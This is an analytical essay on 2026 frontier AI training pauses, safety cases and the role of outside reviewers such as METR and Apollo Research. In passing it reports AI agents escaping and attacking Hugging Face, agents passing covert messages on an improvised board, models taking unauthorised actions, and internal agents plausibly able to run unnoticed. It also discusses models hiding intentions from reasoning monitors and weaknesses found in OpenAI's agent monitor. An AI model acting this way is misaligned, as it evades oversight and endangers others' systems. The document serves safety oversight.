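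People outside OpenAI also benefited from this work. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have since released updated versions. If OpenAI had weighed only its own costs and benefits when deciding whether to pause, it would have left out this benefit to others.

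OpenAI had at least three options for internet access. It could keep live internet access and rely on monitoring, use a stored copy, or isolate its training systems completely. It says complete isolation is not feasible for now because some monitoring and testing need outside connections.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that if data centres were separated from the internet, research teams would practically have to work inside them. He considered this a very large burden for a company that did it alone, and wasn't sure the security gains would justify it. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) relays his remarks.

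Adler is describing an expensive option, so his objection is mainly about desirability. OpenAI's objection is closer to a claim of infeasibility, but it concerns isolating everything at once. The company might be able to isolate a few of its most dangerous runs completely and leave the rest connected to its monitoring systems. That would be a separate option that needs its own assessment.

It isn't yet clear how well models learn from the stored web compared with the live one. OpenAI says it will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company hasn't explained what those safeguards would be. If OpenAI later restores access, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it did so because its safeguards had improved enough or because its rivals had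 got ahead.

### Anthropic's two slowdowns

In August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training anyway. It had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned pretraining researchers to security and safeguard work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features.

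Each team that Anthropic reassigned had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. This is better than setting an end date, because a team that falls behind has to keep working until it meets the criteria. But Anthropic chose the criteria and judges whether the teams have met them.

Anthropic's second slowdown is more informative because, according to Amodei, no safety incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is meanwhile improving the model's alignment and making the weights harder to steal, and that it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects are continuing. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release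 to focus on safety work* reports that the company has also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another.

Amodei says six weeks is a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 percent of the lead he estimates over China. Anthropic could therefore lose its place among American companies long before a Chinese company overtook it. Amodei opposes an AI pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, but by his estimate, using up the American lead would take at least four such delays.

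TechTrenches, whose author is very critical of Anthropic, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. In the prospectus it filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the author accepts that Anthropic delayed something.

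The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's business yet. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. TechTrenches warns that investment funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a stock index, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Any lost sales would come later, when the next model arrives late.

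### A restriction imposed by the government

The suspension of Fable 5 is the only case in the table where the developer didn't choose the option. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, the government revoked public access because of security fears, then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. The essay's author, a former White House staffer who says the piece doesn't represent OpenAI's views, considers the government's concerns legitimate but its method harmful.

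The author's main complaint is that nobody, including the government, knew what a developer had to show to get permission. Safety cases had no standard to meet, so the author expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until one existed. Officials could restrict competing models, which developers say they can't do themselves, but had no stated rule for deciding when to do it.

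Delay is also expensive because companies earn back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, Anthropic's 19-day suspension of Fable used up about 16 percent of it. The author adds that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell worldwide, so lasting restrictions could leave them with far more computing capacity than they can use.

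A suspension can also make safeguards harder to improve. Anthropic had released Fable with very tight restrictions on some uses, and the author thinks the company could have learned from ordinary customers which ones were safe to relax. This is a reason to prefer a narrower release to none, since even a few hundred vetted users would provide some evidence, though they might be too few to reveal rare problems.

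### Pausing alone

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone in 2026 while competing with each other, so competition does not make pausing alone impossible. Even the longer hold on Mythos did not ruin Anthropic. In November, the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

However, these pauses were short, and the developers kept doing other work. OpenAI moved chips to other models, and Anthropic kept selling its existing ones. The pauses therefore don't show that a developer could stop all frontier training for a year. A developer that did so could lose a lead of several months, and its customers, investors and best researchers would have time to leave.

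Most of the pauses also followed an incident, when continuing might have led to a second, more damaging one. The developers usually chose when to stop and restart, so they could avoid the pauses that would have hurt them most. Anthropic's six-week delay did not follow an incident, but Anthropic did choose its timing.

It is harder to tell whether the pauses lowered total risk. OpenAI fixed weaknesses during its September pause, which probably made its training safer. But total risk also depends on how the developer used its chips instead and on what other companies did in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after OpenAI's model escaped. The timing was probably a coincidence, but the release shows that one developer's pause doesn't stop the others.

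Adler told Fortune (2026) that the summer slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted developers to agree on a predictable pace that others can verify, and to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new Opus or Mythos model until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone caught up with Opus 5.5. Because of legal concerns, he didn't ask Anthropic to announce this. An unannounced hold could have slowed the race a little, but OpenAI couldn't have factored a commitment it didn't know about into its next decision.

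## Who draws up the list of options, and what outside reviewers add

When OpenAI and Anthropic held back models in 2026, they rarely named the options they had rejected. Their staff had presumably discussed several, but the people who write a safety case decide which options the decision-maker sees. Outside reviewers usually join after the list is final.

### Who writes, who criticises and who decides

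Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the risk report. They then ask colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the company's safety policy. Under that policy, these two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

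Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. An extra check is useful there because the argument that rivals would do it anyway is easy to abuse. But Anthropic doesn't need this approval if it argues that a model's risk is low in absolute terms, even if a three-month delay would have made the risk much lower.

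Nobody in this procedure has the job of proposing an alternative. An employee could still propose one, since at least 200 employees receive the full report.

According to OpenAI (2025), its Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several departments, advises the company's leaders, who make the final decisions under the board's oversight. The board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model, and OpenAI promised it regular reports on later models. The committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, so it controls one important alternative. But it works from assessments written by staff, which may not cover what a delay would achieve.

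AISI, the British institute, recommends separating the writer of a safety case, a red team that attacks its argument, and the decision-maker (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*). The red team either sends the safety case back with comments or passes it on, and the decision-maker has the same choice. The red team can come from another organisation.

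This gives critics more power than they have at Anthropic, where they can comment on a report but can't stop it from reaching the chief executive. It doesn't necessarily lengthen the list of options, though, because a red team, like the writers of a risk case, only has to look for flaws in the proposal. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues also suggest that developers could maintain a safety case throughout development. A red team that read the early drafts could propose changes while they were still easy to make.

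### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if the risk report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't tell whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that Anthropic has removed that much.

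Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and says he would at least do so next time.

The Trust must approve the reviewers. They need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, and they can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or live with, date or be related to anyone who works there. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies. Between them, the reviewers see the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They comment on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and must recommend ways to reduce the risk further.

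This last duty is the closest the companies' policies come to giving outside reviewers a right to add options. However, Anthropic doesn't have to answer the recommendations, and they tend to come after the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive has normally approved the report by then, so the comments can arrive more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at a report, and that it may require this later.

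An outsider who joins earlier has more to choose from.

| When the reviewer joins | Options that are still fairly cheap |
|---|---|
| Before training | Filter the training data, train a smaller model, don't train |
| After training | Do more safety training, keep the model away from staff |
| After staff start using it | Delay the release, build a stronger filter, admit only vetted users |
| After release | Monitor more, tighten the filters, withdraw the model |

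If the developer publishes the weights, the last row is nearly empty, so reviewers have to examine an open release early. In 2025, the research nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) reviewed experiments in which OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. METR (2025) gave 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and to its Safety Advisory Group, which advises on releases.

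OpenAI set the scope of METR's review and had to approve what METR published about it. The review covered whether an attacker could push the model past OpenAI's danger thresholds, not whether OpenAI should publish the weights or only sell access to the model.

### What METR's reviews have added

In October 2025, Anthropic released its first report on sabotage, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), along with METR's review of it. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report describes itself as practice for future obligations. METR has since reviewed further reports, and three of its reviews include recommendations under the heading of risk reduction.

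| Review | What METR recommended | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Avoid training that could teach a model to hide its reasoning | Suggested steps in this direction for future models |
| | Try filtering discussions of scheming out of the training data, or making the model unlearn them | METR reports no response |
| | Predict models' performance in advance | METR reports no response |
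| February and March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Monitor close to 100% of Claude Code use instead of 10% | Still a recommendation after Anthropic revised its report |
| | Use several different models, and ideally people, for important checks | Still a recommendation after the revision |
| May 2026: automated research | Run larger and more detailed staff surveys | METR's verdict stayed the same after planned revisions |
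| | Report earlier signs of progress in AI | As above |

The list is short, and Anthropic had at least started to act on one of the measures in it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's staff had already thought of the others, or whether the company has adopted any since. Anthropic's policy does include a plan to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems. That would partly provide the wider monitoring METR wants, but the policy doesn't mention a connection.

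All seven recommendations concern mitigations or better evidence. None was to delay, narrow or cancel a release. The most likely reason is that METR agreed each time that the risk was very low, which makes a delay hard to justify. The models were also already in use. METR's advice about training data, for example, could only help later models, because Anthropic had finished training the ones under review.

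METR has contributed more by checking facts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR describes asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

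That correction affects the choice between options. If training has taught a model to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning will catch less and is a weaker substitute for holding the model back.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants in a staff survey thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace a junior researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them and recommended proper tests of the model's abilities.

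METR (2026) updated this review in March and dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had revised its text in response. Reviewers can thus get a developer to fix an argument within weeks, but a change to the safeguards may take longer or never happen.

The harshest verdict came in May, when METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence on automated research didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Among other things, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took planned revisions into account and reached the same conclusion.

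METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because new evidence had appeared since the release. For instance, nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field of research. In its sabotage review, METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Late reviews therefore make releases look safer partly because the releases have already gone well. A reviewer advising before the release would have had none of this evidence, and might reasonably have suggested starting with a smaller group of users.

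### Outside reports on the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR's report, dated August 26 in *Featured Research* (2026), covers how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI had already tightened its restrictions and announced a pause in training by then, so the report came too late to suggest those measures. Outside recommendations that OpenAI adopted after the attack are hard to find.

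In October, METR (2026) reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A developer choosing between more monitoring and a pause needs to know about such weaknesses, because they make monitoring less effective.

The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) claims there was an earlier opportunity. It says an OpenAI team noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages on an improvised board, but didn't understand what this meant. OpenAI later rebuilt the service after the agents crashed it, which wiped the board. If that is right, the most useful time to suggest stopping was two months before the attack, when outside reviewers had no report to read.

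METR has also written its own assessment without starting from a developer's report. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on a small scale without people's knowledge. An outside reviewer with access to all four companies can examine options for joint action that none of their own safety cases would include.

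### Lists that outsiders have drawn up

Researchers have also compiled lists of safety measures that aren't specific to one model. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) took 27 measures from earlier publications and asked 76 experts to rate how much each would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. The experts could also mark a measure as not yet technically feasible.

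At least 91 percent of respondents considered each measure technically feasible. The most popular was reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, which 70 to 91 percent thought would work, depending on the risk. For third-party audits before release, the range was 62 to 87 percent.

Measures that restrain developers also got reasonably good support. Between 51 and 78 percent of the experts supported third-party limits that would immediately halt development or deployment if a developer crossed them, and 97 percent thought such limits were technically feasible. Between 51 and 62 percent supported releasing powerful models in stages. None of the 27 measures was simply to postpone a release, so the results don't show how many experts would support that.

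These answers don't show whether a developer could take such measures alone. The survey covered only technical feasibility, on the assumption that the law would require each measure and competent regulators would enforce it. That assumption removes the problem of competition, which is the main reason developers give for calling restraint infeasible. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry. The survey is also two years old and measured opinions, so it can't show how well any measure works on current models. It is more useful as a list of options, because a reviewer could go through the 27 measures and ask a developer which ones it had considered.

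*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer process, designed for outside assessors of ordinary AI systems. The assessors interview everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, score the project against a table of good practice, and recommend improvements. The process starts earlier in a project, at the "value proposition" stage, when the organisation works out what the system is for. Assessors can therefore ask whether a simpler tool without AI, such as a published points system for allocating housing, would do the job.

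Kim and colleagues tried the process on a tool that labels business documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They found early signs that it uncovers problems specific to each system, and that the timing of an assessment matters. Two trials by the process's own designers are weak evidence that it would work elsewhere, and neither involved a frontier model. For a frontier developer, the equivalent question would be whether an existing model, or a smaller one, could do most of what the new one is for.

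### Giving reviewers the power to add options

The simplest reform would let a reviewer add options to the list and require the developer to assess them as thoroughly as its own. In the biology example with a factor of 10, a reviewer could have reversed the conclusion by adding the missing option of a three-month delay.

If outside reviewers can add options to the list, one who opposed the whole project could add fifty and overload the staff, so the rules would need a limit, perhaps three per review. The reviewer should also have to say roughly how each option would reduce the risk. That is less than courts demanded of the opponents in *Vermont Yankee*, and an outsider with access to the developer's evidence is better placed to meet it. REACH already lets third parties submit alternatives, but they usually don't have access to the applicant's internal information.

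Under its current policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to recommend further ways to reduce risk. It would only have to ask for these recommendations sooner and assess each serious one as an option.

Most outside testers assess the options a developer has listed and do not add new ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for third-party assessments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. A tester who finds that a model can help design a toxin provides evidence about one listed option, but this testing won't add an option the developer left out, such as delaying release.

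### Access before the decision

Outside reviewers brought in before a decision often have too little time for their review. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators frequently get limited access to models, limited information and short deadlines. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

A full review takes weeks. METR's first review of Anthropic took 69 days, from August 20 to October 28, 2025. Its review of the Opus 4.6 report took 29 days from start to publication, with a first draft after two weeks. If every release had to wait 69 days, developers would lose much of the period in which a new model earns back its costs. If releases don't wait, reviews can fall far behind. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events up to July 15, and METR published its reviews of two sections on October 20 and November 5. Anthropic had released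 Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

A developer could avoid most of the delay by having the list of options reviewed separately from the evidence. Checking whether a model hides its intentions may take months, but an experienced reviewer could read a two-page list in a morning and propose additions within a week. The developer could send out the list as soon as it had a release in mind, while still running its own tests. The slower review of the evidence could follow, and might finish after the release if the risk was low and the developer could still withdraw the model. Open weights can't be withdrawn, so the full review would have to finish before their release.

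### A public reply to each rejected option

METR recommended in February 2026 that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. Readers of the two reviews can't tell whether Anthropic thought this was too expensive, technically difficult, pointless, or a good idea that needed more time, though the company could have explained its view in one sentence.

Suppose monitoring a session at Anthropic adds about 20 percent to the computing it uses, the figure OpenAI reported, and all sessions are about the same size. Monitoring a tenth of them adds 2 percent to the total, and monitoring all of them adds 20 percent. Anthropic could reply that it wasn't willing to use another 18 percent to catch a kind of misbehaviour it considered very unlikely. METR could dispute the computing estimate, the likelihood or Anthropic's judgement, and a later reader could check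 whether the reason still applied.

Replies like this take little effort to write and don't give the reviewer a veto. They would also create a record, which would help with the problem in the table above, where most of the entries on Anthropic's response are inferred from its silence. But a company can reply to everything with the same phrase, such as "Not feasible at this time", so the rule would have to require the company to state the kind of obstacle and what would remove it.

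### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company could hear about an option on the day the developer drops it, which is impossible for someone who reads only the finished report.

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement in October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to colleagues. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Withholding the architecture may affect the list of options, because an evaluator who can't see how a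 model works internally will struggle to suggest a design that is easier to monitor.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. This is an improvement on the Opus 4.6 review, when Anthropic could have blocked publication but didn't.

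According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish its review of the weapons chapter in Anthropic's August report.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get only the access each assessment needs instead of the general access an employee has.

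Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims concern whether OpenAI's present approach is safe, so Apollo could confirm all four without learning whether OpenAI had considered a smaller training run.

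The rules on publication may also make rejected options difficult to report. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. People often reject an option in conversation and write nothing down, so Apollo may have no files to check, as it would with test results. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, which is a valuable protection.

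Employees also have to feel able to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who worry about their jobs are unlikely to tell an evaluator much about abandoned plans. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help.

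### Secrets, money and too few experts

Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, and a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the same information can be both valuable to competitors and relevant to a model's risk. But METR checked the five passages Anthropic had removed from the Opus 4.6 report and found that they had little influence on its conclusions. It thought publishing them would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much. A list of options should usually be easier to share than details of training, because the main secret in it is likely to be the release date, which becomes public when the model is released.

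Outside reviewers' independence is hard to secure, partly because the companies choose them. Even METR, which accepts no payment for this work, relies on developers for access and free use of their models. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to recommend a less disruptive change, such as a better survey, rather than a three-month delay.

Anthropic's treatment of METR is some evidence against this suspicion. In its May review, METR said publicly that Anthropic's report didn't support its own conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR much greater access five months later. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews so far, and nobody knows how a developer would treat a reviewer who called for it to withdraw its best-selling model.

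Commercial ties are a plainer conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own rules for reviewing risk reports say that a reviewer's success shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies. Accenture may meet that standard because it has many other clients, but it could still lose a valuable partner by recommending a long delay. Funding from a public body or a levy on all developers would weaken the incentive to avoid such a recommendation, provided the developer didn't also choose who received the money.

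Outside reviewers are also in short supply. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and thinks small teams find real problems only in the areas they have time to examine.

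The three-week attack on OpenAI's monitors fits his description, since two people found real weaknesses in one system. If evaluators can't cover everything, they have to choose what to examine, and asking about alternatives takes relatively little effort. More people can also help answer the question. Few outsiders can judge whether a model is hiding its reasoning, but a biologist can say whether her laboratory would mind waiting three months for the model, and a hospital's head of security can say whether vetting would keep out the people he worries about.
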